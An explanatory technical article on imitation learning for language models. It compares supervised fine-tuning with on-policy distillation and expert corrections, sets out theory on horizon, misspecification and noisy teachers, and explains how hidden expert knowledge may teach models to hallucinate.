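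SFT made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worse at following instructions, even when Thinking Machines Lab trained it on the model's own responses. The suggested explanation is that any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each update changes the model a little, and the fixed responses gradually stop being typical of what it would write. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student keeps writing new text and the teacher stays the same.

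### Compressed models that get stuck in loops

Compressed models provide the clearest evidence that a model's own text can lead it into error. To save memory, developers *quantise* a model by storing its weights with less precision, which slightly alters every prediction. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed four small models to fewer than three bits per weight, then retrained them on fixed text with an uncompressed model as the teacher. On average, the compressed models regained 82 per cent of the original performance on short questions, but only 35 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that need longer answers.

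Chen and colleagues examined one model's answers to 200 of these problems. After the retraining on fixed text, 70 per cent of the answers ended in a repeated phrase, compared with 12 per cent for the uncompressed model. On-policy distillation reduced the share to 17 per cent. Across all four models, it raised the performance regained on MATH-500 from 35 to 70 per cent, a much larger gain than more training on fixed text produced. The students also received a reward for correct answers, so the teacher's feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

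### Letting the expert take over

A programming agent may take dozens of turns to fix a bug. Lauffer explains that DAgger is awkward for such tasks because the expert supplies only one action at a time. The expert never finishes the fix, so a developer can't run the software's tests to check the expert's advice.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have an expert model finish bug fixes that the student model starts. The student works on a bug up to a randomly chosen turn, at most the thirtieth. The expert then receives the whole history, without being told that another model did the earlier work, and continues to the end. The researchers keep the run only if the repaired code passes its tests, and train the student by supervised fine-tuning on the expert's part alone. In one run, the student searched for a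 bug for 29 turns without finding it, and the expert then located and fixed it.

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. The team tested the models on SWE-bench Verified:

| Further training of the student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 ordinary expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary ones | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 ordinary ones | 40.0% |

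Of the benchmark's 500 bugs, the student fixed 15 to 20 more with corrections than with cloning. The gain is modest, but the better-performing mixtures used no more training runs than cloning. In a smaller test, switching to the expert after the first six turns worked slightly better than switching earlier, at about 32.5 per cent against 31 per cent.

Lauffer and colleagues had to exclude the student's part of each run from the loss. When they trained on it as well, the score fell to 31.8 per cent, which cancelled nearly all the benefit. They also had to remove runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in succession. Including these runs reduced the score to 36.4 per cent, even though some of them had passed every test.

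Ishmam and Marino object that once the expert takes over, the states and the writing style are the expert's again. In their method for web agents, the teacher reads a failed run, finds the first wrong step and rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and action from there on. The teacher bases each correction on a page the student actually saw and imitates the student's way of writing. Their students scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained by cloning, by reinforcement learning or on other teacher edits.

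### When the teacher is on unfamiliar ground

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher predicting well from any point the student reaches. But the teacher may never have produced anything like a student's error-filled run, and it too may predict badly when continuing from one. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this the "prefix trap".

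They compare the actual training objective with an ideal one, in which a perfect adviser would correct the student in exactly the states it reaches. At each step, the difference between the two is at most

2B × D + E.

D measures how much the histories used in training differ from those the student would produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the average error, over the training histories, from treating the teacher's advice as perfect, and B is a limit on the size of the loss. Training on the student's own histories makes D zero but can make E large, while using the teacher's histories keeps E small but increases D.

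*Prefix replay* is a compromise in which the student writes single actions within runs recorded from the teacher. The developer records complete runs, including everything the teacher's tools returned. In training, the program picks a step in one of these runs, gives the student the history up to that point and lets it write the next action. The teacher scores the tokens of that action, but the program never carries it out, so the student trains without a live search engine or Python interpreter. If the teacher learned by reinforcement learning, its recorded runs already exist.

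The later a step comes in a run, the less likely the student would have been to reach it by the same route. Prefix replay therefore selects early steps more often, and each step is 0.6 times as likely to be selected as the one before it. In a long run, the first three steps get about 78 per cent of the training.

Liao and colleagues compared replay with ordinary on-policy distillation, using Qwen3 models of several sizes:

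| Task | Student size | Teacher size | Ordinary on-policy distillation | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Python | 4B | 4B | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics with Python | 4B | 8B | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics with Python | 4B | 30B | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics with Python | 8B | 30B | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | 4B | 4B | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | 4B | 8B | 39.1 | 39.0 |

Replay was at least four times faster per run. It did slightly better in mathematics and about the same in search, where Liao and colleagues think the teachers remained reliable on the students' histories. They also say that replay helps most when teacher and student differ most, but the mathematics results fit this only loosely, since the gain was larger with a 4-billion-parameter teacher than with a 30-billion-parameter one. Their explanation is better supported by another test, in which the student did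 worse when they kept the same teacher but took the histories from larger or stronger models, as expected if a teacher is most reliable on histories like its own.

After ordinary SFT on the teachers' runs, the student scored only 46.1 in mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter teacher and 45.0 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Replay also uses the teacher's histories, so much of its advantage over SFT must come from having the student write the action and the teacher score it.

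### Learning from a worse teacher

A student need not inherit all the faults of a teacher that only gives advice. Nie tested this on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small pretrained model, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Nie deliberately damaged one copy of the model with overly aggressive SFT and used it as the teacher. To check for wider damage, Nie also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

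| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| After gentle SFT | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| Damaged teacher | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |

The student beat its teacher on all three tests. According to Nie, the teacher could still produce sensible next steps but tended to lead itself into bad states, and the student learned from the teacher's suggestions in other states. In mathematics, however, the student gained less than two percentage points over the original model, while gentle SFT gained more than six. When the gently trained model was the teacher, the student scored 0.512, the same as its teacher.

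In these runs the teacher wrote a short continuation from a point in the student's response, and the student learned to reproduce it. When the student instead matched the teacher's probabilities for just the next token, its GSM8K score fell to 0.040. Nie suggests that guidance on one token doesn't teach a model how to finish a solution. But Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab also compared probabilities one token at a time, and their students improved, so some detail of Nie's set-up may have caused the drop.

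Nie is the study's only author, used one model and one GPU, and offers the result as support for a hypothesis rather than as a benchmark result. But Liao and colleagues also had students that outscored their teacher. Their 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 49.9 in mathematics, lower than its students trained by ordinary on-policy distillation and by replay, but higher than the student trained by SFT on the teacher's runs.

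### What it costs

SFT can reuse the same demonstrations indefinitely, but on-policy distillation needs new text from the student for every update. Running the teacher takes less compute than its size suggests, because it only reads the student's text and can process all the tokens at once. Training can also use partial responses, since the penalties don't depend on how a response ends. For agents, the environment requires additional computing resources. Liao and colleagues' ordinary on-policy runs needed 32 simultaneous tool calls and, for search, 80 gigabytes of GPU memory for the tool alone.

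The standard method also requires the teacher's probabilities, but the strongest closed models provide only text, as Ishmam and Marino point out. They therefore had their teacher edit the student's work. Lauffer and colleagues' expert corrections also work with text alone. Even an open teacher is hard to use if it divides text into different tokens from the student. For this reason, Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026) chose a teacher from the same family as their student in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

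A model can also match its teacher without doing a task well. Ramos and colleagues therefore trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model first with SFT, then with both a reward for good answers and a penalty for departing from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The model's average score on RULER, a test of handling long documents, rose from 64.5 to 74.8. Leaving out the SFT stage gave worse results overall. Some developers do without a separate teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the example of Composer 2.5, a model from the code-editor company Cursor that was trained by self-distillation.

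## When are fixed demonstrations good enough?

SFT learns from a fixed file of demonstrations. In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved that under some conditions a long task is no harder to clone this way than a short one, although the quadratic bound suggests that fixed demonstrations will be inadequate for long tasks. The main condition is that the expert is *realisable*, meaning that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. The demonstrations must also come from the expert whose performance the developer wants to match. Researchers have since traced the advantage of online methods to cases where one of these conditions fails.

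### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster and colleagues start from whole trajectories rather than from the clone's error rate per step, as the quadratic bound does. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to each action and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, so when behaviour cloning maximises the summed log probabilities of the expert's actions, it also maximises the probability of the whole recorded trajectories.

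A simplified version of the argument assumes that the learner chooses from a finite list of policies, Π, where |Π| is the number of policies. The list includes the expert's policy, and every policy on it is *deterministic*, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. If a policy would have acted differently from the expert at any point in a demonstration, it gives that demonstration zero probability, so training rules it out.

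Now take a candidate that would disagree with the expert at least once in a fraction q of the expert's runs. It survives N demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). The chance that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most |Π| · e^(−qN). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for q gives

q = log(|Π| / δ) / N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving candidate disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction q of runs. For a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, q is 1.8 per cent. The horizon T does not appear in the formula because a single disagreement rules out a candidate, whether the run has 10 steps or 10,000.

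A developer needs to know how the clone does in its own runs, not just how well it matches the expert in the expert's runs. The clone and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree. The clone therefore leaves the expert's path in its own runs with the same probability, q, that it would disagree with the expert at least once in an expert's run. If a run can give at most R reward, leaving the path loses at most R, so the clone's expected reward is at most Rq below the expert's.

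The full theorem also covers candidates that spread their probability over several actions. In place of q it uses the squared *Hellinger distance*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If P(τ) is the probability that the expert produces trajectory τ, and Q(τ) the probability that the clone does, then

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))², summed over all trajectories.

D² is 0 when the two behave identically and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. Suppose the expert always follows one path and the clone leaves it in 10 per cent of runs. Then D² = (1 − √0.9)² + 0.1 = 0.103, so for small errors it is nearly the same as the share of runs that go differently. For a deterministic, realisable expert, Foster and colleagues prove a limit on the shortfall that fails to hold no more than a fraction δ of the time:

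J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / N,

where J is now expected total reward, π* is the expert and π̂ is the clone. With the numbers above, the shortfall is at most 15 per cent of R.

The horizon can still enter through R or through Π. If a task gives one point for a correct final answer, R is 1 however long the answer is. If it gives up to one point per step, R equals T. The size of Π depends on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does when it predicts each token with the same weights. If it has separate parameters for each step, with |Π₁| options at each, the list has |Π₁|^T entries and its logarithm grows in proportion to T. Leaving out constants, the shortfall is then:

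| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One point at the end | log\|Π\| / N | T log\|Π₁\| / N |
| Up to one point per step | T log\|Π\| / N | T² log\|Π₁\| / N |

Only the bottom right cell is quadratic, and that is also the case where DAgger clearly helps, provided the expert can recover from mistakes. With shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no online method can improve on cloning in every case. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. A mistake loses at most one point if the expert takes over afterwards, but every method, online or offline, still has an expected shortfall of at least order T/N.

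### Why the quadratic bound is still true

The quadratic bound, εT², takes the error rate per step, ε, as given, but that rate depends on how the clone learned. Suppose training has reduced q to 1 per cent and the task awards at most one point per step. If the clone makes just one wrong choice in each spoiled run, as at the fork in the road, then ε is q/T, or 0.0001 for a run of 100 steps and 0.00001 for a run of 1,000. The error rate per step shrinks as the run gets longer, so the bound becomes qT, which grows only linearly with the length of the run.

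The errors may instead bunch together, so that the clone disagrees with the expert at every step of one run in a hundred. Then ε is 1 per cent however long the runs are, and εT² equals qT². That figure greatly overstates the expected loss, because only one run in a hundred is spoiled and a spoiled run can lose at most T points. Either way, the expected loss is at most qT.

The same reasoning weakens LeCun's argument that long answers are bound to fail. His formula, (1 − e)^n, holds the error rate per token, e, fixed as the number of tokens, n, grows. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, training on longer demonstrations lowers that rate, so the chance of an error somewhere in the answer need not rise. They therefore expect that the drift people observe in language models comes from difficulty fitting the expert well, for instance because of the architecture, data or training procedure,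 and not from predicting one token at a time.

### Experts who vary

People seldom answer a question the same way twice, and a teacher model that samples its tokens also gives varying answers. For such experts the shortfall can shrink as 1/√N instead of 1/N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When the task gives rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². Online methods face the same limit.

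How bad this gets depends on whether the expert's variation affects its reward. Foster and colleagues measure this with a variance, σ², which adds up over the run how much the expert's random choices change its expected future reward. If a tutor sometimes writes "therefore" and sometimes "so", and the choice doesn't affect whether the solution is right, it adds nothing to σ². When σ² is zero, the faster rate returns, apart from a factor of log N. A good deal of the variation in written answers is probably harmless in this way, though nobody has measured how much.

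### From theorem to practice

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training a neural network as the expert and cloning it with a fresh network of the same design. The shared design guarantees that the expert is realisable. They scaled the rewards so that R did not grow with the horizon.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk to the right. Researchers varied the run from 50 to 500 steps and the data from 5 to 500 demonstrations, and found that the length of the run barely affected how far the clone fell short of the expert. In the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs gave slightly better clones, probably because each demonstration then contained more examples. For Walker2d, the Hellinger distance and the loss on held-out demonstrations both tracked the clone's reward closely. Held-out loss was a much poorer guide for InstructGPT, but the walking expert always took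 the same action in a given state, while a contractor could answer the same prompt in different ways.

The test on text gave a less clear result. A small transformer received the start of a string of brackets, such as "([", and had to close them all in the right order using exactly T further symbols. With thousands of demonstrations and T between 10 and 40, the shortfall rose with T. Foster and colleagues explain that a longer string needs a more complex policy, so Π must grow as well. They show that the expert's weights, a rough indicator of complexity, grew markedly with T. In a simple driving game, where the weights grew much less, the shortfall rose only mildly. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result and rests on an indirect measure. It also makes the theorem less reassuring for language models, because longer language tasks are often harder too.

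The theorem describes how the need for data grows, and can't be used to work out how much a real model needs. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. Counting each as a candidate makes log|Π| about 78 billion, so the bound would fall below R only after some 600 billion demonstrations. (Treating near-identical policies as one gives smaller figures, but nobody has a useful count for large networks.)

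It also assumes that training finds the best fit. Foster and colleagues show that if training falls short of the best total log probability by some amount per trajectory, the limit on D² can rise by twice that amount. For a language model, a shortfall of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which raises the limit by 2. D² can never exceed 2, so the limit then guarantees nothing. Imperfect training can therefore make the guarantee depend on the length of the run again.

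### When no setting of the parameters fits

A small student usually can't reproduce everything a large teacher does, so the expert is not realisable. This is called *misspecification*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that the horizon T matters again under misspecification. If the best policy the student can represent is at a squared distance ε² from the expert, SFT can learn one at a squared distance of order ε²T.

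Suppose an expert has one fixed 500-token response for each prompt, and the student can represent only two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 999 out of 1,000 prompts, but on the last one it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of only 1/e, or about 0.37. Policy B gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of 0.9991 on every prompt.

| Policy | Average loss per response | Responses that differ from the expert's |
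|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 nats | 0.1% |
| B | 0.45 nats | 36% |

B has the lower SFT loss because A's one bad prompt alone adds 500 nats, but someone who cares about whole responses would choose A. If the student could represent the expert's policy, this problem would not arise, because that policy would have the lowest loss.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the demonstrations contain enough information to find a policy whose squared distance is within a constant factor of the best, whatever the horizon. The known method, the ρ-estimator, compares candidate policies with each other and takes far too much computing to be practical. They also prove that any method that adds up a loss for each token can be worse than the best by a factor of order T. For a simplified kind of language model with fixed features, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard assumption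 from cryptography. They found a modest exception for a vocabulary of two tokens, where a developer can divide the factor by any constant K, but the computing required rises steeply with K.

The limit on token-by-token losses also applies to online methods. So although misspecification makes SFT worse, on this analysis it doesn't explain why on-policy distillation should be any better.

### A large distance and a small gap

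One way out is to judge the student only by how well it does the task, rather than by how closely it resembles the teacher. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large reasoning model, with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. Each model answered every question from two years of the AIME mathematics competition 14 times, giving 840 answers per model.

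The student and its teacher wrote very differently. Based on answer length alone, the distance between their answers was at least 30 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent means no overlap. The share of answers containing "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, and the share containing "maybe" by 23. Yet the student's accuracy was only 5.5 points lower. A guarantee based on the distance would have allowed an accuracy gap at least five times as large, because the distance also counts differences in style and length, which made up much of it here.

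Zhang and colleagues then tested whether SFT does worse than on-policy distillation when the expert is realisable. They took a model, improved it by reinforcement learning and used the result as the expert. The student was a copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, so some setting of its weights was certain to match the expert. They did this with three sets of problems:

- Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model
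- GSM8K's school mathematics, with a Llama model of about the same size
- DeepScaleR, a collection of harder mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model

On all three, SFT brought the student up to the expert's level. On-policy distillation from the same expert was neither more accurate nor faster to train. The accuracy result fits Foster and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't cover how quickly training converges.

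SFT did much worse with other experts. On Countdown, Zhang and colleagues trained the student on reference solutions, and on GSM8K on answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets over 95 per cent of the problems right. In both cases the student fell well short of its expert. (They did not try a non-realisable expert on DeepScaleR.)

The choice of expert also affected how much the student forgot. Learning GSM8K from the realisable expert lowered the student's score on the MMLU exam questions by no more than half a point, with either SFT or on-policy distillation. Training on DeepSeek's answers lowered it by more than two points. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than any in training, both students of the realisable expert matched it, while the student trained on the reference solutions did much worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training data cause forgetting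 and poor generalisation, and that SFT itself is blamed too much. This is hard to reconcile with the damage that Thinking Machines Lab saw after SFT on a model's own responses, since no expert could be easier for a model to represent than itself.

These experiments change both whether the student can represent the expert and how similar the two are at the start. The student can represent a model produced by a little reinforcement learning, but that model also begins with much the same wording and habits as the student. The student can't reproduce DeepSeek's answers, which are also written in a different style. The results therefore can't separate the effect of an expert the student is unable to copy from the effect of one that is merely very different from it.

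### Failing in a single step

Zhang and colleagues argue that a non-realisable expert causes trouble even when the horizon is one, so that errors have no time to build up. Their example treats a whole response as a single action. Each prompt has three possible responses, which one might think of as follows:

- a short, direct solution, which is always correct but beyond the student
- a long solution by method A, which the student can write
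- a long solution by method B, which the student can also write

For any prompt, only one of the two long methods, A or B, works. The expert knows which, but it gives the direct solution 99 per cent of the time and the working long method 1 per cent of the time. The student has to choose between A and B for each prompt, and 99 in 100 demonstrations contain no information about which is right. A capable student may therefore learn very little from an excellent expert.

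In general, let C be the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best possible student's probability to the expert's. In the example, C is 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that on some tasks every offline method falls short by at least order C log|Π| / N, with this bound capped at complete failure. When the expert is realisable and C is 1, the bound agrees with Foster and colleagues' result.

An online student can write the rare response itself instead of waiting for the expert to write it. When it writes a solution by method A, the teacher gives that solution a probability of either 1 per cent or zero. In this idealised case, one query shows which. But the student must first produce such a solution, so the number of queries depends on how often the starting model writes one.

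### Choosing a teacher the student can follow

A teacher's probabilities reflect its taste in style as well as what is correct, and a limited student may have to give up one for the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an example that amounts to throwing darts at a wall, where any dart above a horizontal line scores. The expert aims two units above the line and two to the left of centre. Two students try to copy it, but neither can match its aim exactly. The first can move its aim only up and down, so it aims two units above the line and scores 97.7 per cent of the time, as often as the expert. The second can move its aim only along a diagonal that rises to the right. Its closest match to the expert is a point on the horizontal line, so it scores half the time.

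For the general case they split the teacher's score for a response into a part that tracks correctness, with strength α, and a remainder that covers all other preferences. If training comes within ε of the best achievable score, the student's accuracy is within

(ε + δ) / α

of the best student's, where δ now stands for the most that the teacher's other preferences can favour a less accurate student. Distillation works well if the teacher cares mainly about correctness, which makes α large. It also works if the student can't act on the teacher's other preferences, which makes δ small.

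To test this, the team distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's score on AIME problems from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent, while R1-Distill-7B raised it only to 27.1 per cent. The formula also favoured Skywork, but it was estimated from 162 saved versions of the student from these same training runs, so it explains the result after the fact rather than predicting it. The test also included only two teachers, which is a small sample.

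The paper does not directly compare online and offline imitation of the same non-realisable teacher. It shows SFT failing with one set of teachers and on-policy distillation succeeding with another, and relies on other groups' work for the comparison.

### When the expert slips

The other explanation from June 2026 still assumes that the student can match the expert, but lets the expert make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that at each step the expert acts properly with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action from some noise distribution. The noise might represent typing errors, or the unlikely tokens that a teacher model occasionally picks. The student's goal is to do as well as the expert would without these mistakes.

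A single slip can spoil everything after it. If an early line of a calculation is wrong, the later lines continue from the wrong figure and may contain nothing useful about the right answer. The chance that a demonstration of T steps has no slip is (1 − η)^T, which is LeCun's formula applied to the expert. For a deterministic expert, Sriraman and colleagues show that noise multiplies the number of demonstrations that cloning needs by at most about (1 − η)^−(T+2), even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like. They also construct tasks where the factor is at least about η(1 − η)^−(T+1). With a slip in one step out of a hundred, these come to:

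| Steps | Demonstrations without a slip | Lower limit on the factor | Upper limit on the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.03 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.5 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 234 | 24,000 |

So noise at this level barely matters for a short answer, but it could make cloning hopeless for a long chain of reasoning. The growth starts to matter once η is well above 1/T.

This is a worst case, because many slips do no lasting harm. Some are even useful, as when an expert notices the error and shows how to recover. DART adds noise to produce such recoveries, but its labels are the actions the expert intended, while here the student sees only the action the expert took.

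Online imitation avoids most of the damage because the noisy expert's suggestions are recorded as labels but not carried out. A slip therefore makes one label wrong but doesn't affect later states. For a deterministic expert, noise multiplies the error by about (1 − η)^−2, or 1.02 in the example above, regardless of the length of the run.

The student doesn't need to know how the noise is distributed, as long as the right action is the most common one. If the expert gives the right action with probability at least 1 − η, and the noise never puts more than a share ρ of its weight on any one action, a given wrong action appears with probability at most ηρ. The right action is therefore the most common whenever η(1 + ρ) is less than 1. When the noise is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, this holds for almost any η below 1. The pole-balancing experiments showed the same clean-up effect.

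### Sums and a feverish teacher

Sriraman and colleagues tried this on a toy problem and on school mathematics. They compared SFT, standard on-policy distillation and their own variant, NAIL. In NAIL, the student always generates its most probable token instead of sampling, and the teacher gives feedback on the resulting text. They ran both online methods with forward and with reverse KL.

The toy problem was to add 31 digits from 0 to 6 modulo 7, writing down each running total. When the teacher was a one-layer transformer with perfect accuracy, most of the methods worked and SFT learned fastest, as the theory for a clean, realisable expert would suggest.

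The noisy teacher replaced its answer with a random digit 20 per cent of the time, and after its first wrong digit it wrote only random digits, so only about one run in 340 is free of errors. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. SFT learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries to the teacher. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that a student choosing tokens at random reaches states where the teacher's advice is useless. Training on the student's own text was therefore not enough here, and how the student wrote it mattered just as much. The set-up is also a worst case for demonstrations, because nothing in them after a mistake is useful.

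For the mathematics test, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was the Gemma 3 model with 270 million. The team controlled the noise with *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random as it rises. The teacher solved 59.89 per cent of GSM8K problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4.

With the teacher at temperature 1, all the online methods clearly beat SFT. At temperature 4, the teacher gave no correct answers, and SFT and standard distillation left the student at zero. Only NAIL with reverse KL still taught the student anything. This was possible because raising the temperature makes a model pick lower-ranked tokens more often but does not change which token it ranks first, so its scores for text it did not write still reflect what it learned. Nie's damaged teacher similarly gave better advice than its own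 answers would suggest. In practice, a developer with a teacher at temperature 4 would lower the temperature.

### How far the two accounts agree

Both groups found that SFT is hard to beat when the expert is clean and the student can represent it. Both also found that SFT fell short when the teacher was much larger than the student. Sriraman and colleagues' noise model doesn't cover this result because it assumes that the student can represent the expert, and they acknowledge that the Gemma experiment goes beyond their theory. Zhang and colleagues' account fits the result better. But the teacher was also noisy, since it sampled at temperature 1 and got 40 per cent of problems wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was noise or the student's inability to represent the teacher.

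Sriraman and colleagues take it as established that on-policy distillation beats SFT when the teacher was made by reinforcement learning from the student's own starting model, and they offer noise as the reason. But Zhang and colleagues tested this case on three sets of problems and found no difference between the two methods. Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment, but compared distillation with reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The mechanism that Sriraman and colleagues describe is sound, but the observation that prompted it needs better evidence.

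Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the student matches the expert as it is, including its mistakes, while Sriraman and colleagues ask whether the student matches what the expert would achieve without them. SFT can meet the first standard and fail the second, because a faithful copy of a noisy expert is noisy too. Developers who can check final answers can also discard the spoiled demonstrations, as many already do. This removes the noise from the data, but someone must still generate all the runs that fail the check.

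Like Foster and colleagues' theory, both theories count policies on a finite list, and neither models how gradient descent finds a good one. Zhang and colleagues also treat each response as a single action, so they can't explain why feedback on every token makes on-policy distillation so much faster than reinforcement learning. Most of Sriraman and colleagues' results assume the learner knows the noise exactly. The students trained in the two papers had at most about 3 billion parameters, and no experiment varied the teacher's size and noise separately.

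## What happens when the expert and the model know different things?

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning assumes that the expert and the learner have the same information. But a person writing a demonstration may rely on a remembered fact or a screen that the model has no access to, and the demonstration records only the answer. The model then trains on confident statements without the grounds for them. Many researchers suspect that this teaches language models to *hallucinate*, that is, to present plausible falsehoods as fact.

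### Guessing with the expert's confidence

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites several sources for this suspicion, the earliest by Leo Gao in 2021. Gao's argument applies to any clone whose expert has information the clone lacks.

Suppose a delivery company trains a model on its staff's replies to customers who ask when a parcel will arrive. The staff look at a tracking screen that the transcripts don't include. Of these parcels, 60 per cent arrive on Tuesday, 30 per cent on Wednesday and 10 per cent on Thursday, and the staff always give the right day.

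In the transcripts, the same question gets three different answers for no visible reason. If s is the visible text and h is the hidden fact, the policy with the lowest loss is an average of what the expert would do in each case:

π(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) · π*(a | s, h), summed over the possible values of h.

The clone therefore names Tuesday 60 per cent of the time, Wednesday 30 per cent and Thursday 10 per cent, whatever has happened to the parcel. It is right with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The other 54 per cent of the time, it gives the wrong day as confidently as someone who has just checked. If it always chose the most probable reply, it would be right 60 per cent of the time but would still express no doubt.

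The clone never offers to check, because the staff never needed to. If the screen had failed for 5 per cent of parcels and the staff had told those customers they would find out, the clone would say the same to a random 5 per cent of customers and still give a wrong day to 51 per cent. Suppose a wrong day costs the company £10 and a check costs £1. Always checking would then cost £1 a customer, while guessing would cost an average of £5.40, but the training loss includes neither cost.

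More transcripts wouldn't help, since the clone already matches the staff's replies as well as any policy can, and a stranger couldn't tell its transcripts from theirs. Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the company's case either, because the value of a reply depends on where the parcel is, which the recorded trajectory doesn't include.

A model can also know more than its expert. Gao pointed out that such a model will copy the expert's questions, which it doesn't need to ask, and then ignore the answers. A difference in skill causes the same problem, even when both have the same information. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a clone that is bad at it will rarely use one either, and will get sums wrong.

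Giving the model everything the expert can see would solve the problem in principle. Nakano and colleagues tried to do this with WebGPT by having the contractors and the model use the same browser. But a developer can easily overlook something the expert relied on, and the clone will then fill the gap with a guess, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Taking its own words as evidence

The guess can also affect what the clone writes next. Suppose it has told a customer that the parcel will come on Wednesday, and the customer asks whether to stay at home that day. In the transcripts, whenever an employee had named Wednesday, the parcel came that day, and the employee's next answer was yes. The clone has learned this pattern, so it also answers yes. But it picked Wednesday at random, so the parcel still has only a 30 per cent chance of coming that day.

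Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this error in 2021. The clone treats its own action as evidence about the world, which they describe as a kind of delusion. An employee's statement is good evidence about the parcel because the parcel's location determined what the employee said, but the clone makes its statement without knowing the location, so its statement is not evidence. In the notation of causal inference, P(Wednesday | said "Wednesday") is 1 in the transcripts, but P(Wednesday | do(say "Wednesday")) is 0.3, where "do" marks an action chosen without regard to the hidden fact.

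Ortega and colleagues showed that supervised learning can teach a model to make this distinction, but only if the expert supplies the right action after the model has acted, much as in DAgger. Ordinary demonstrations don't include this feedback. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured may be a related effect, where the hidden fact is the writer's competence.

A clone can also go wrong because its input includes too much information. In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues described *causal confusion* with the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames of video, so the light in one frame predicts braking in the next very well. A clone whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and may never start braking for a pedestrian. It predicts the driver's actions better than a clone with the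 dashboard covered up, but drives worse, because it treats a result of the driver's decision as a reason for it. De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to learn policies that rely on different parts of the input, then find the right one by testing them on the driving task or by asking the expert.

### The name of the Han Solo film

In instruction tuning, the hidden information is often something the expert remembers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to this case in a 2023 talk reported by the news site The Decoder. He described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to produce answers from that graph. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "sci-fi". If the fact is already in the graph, the model learns to look it up and state it.

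Suppose a demonstration gives *Solo* as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but that fact is not in the graph. The answer is correct, but the model can't look it up. Schulman argued that the model learns to answer anyway, and so to make things up. The people who write demonstrations usually can't tell whether the model knows the answer. Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model writes the demonstrations, and predicted that small models like Alpaca would learn to hallucinate more by copying ChatGPT.

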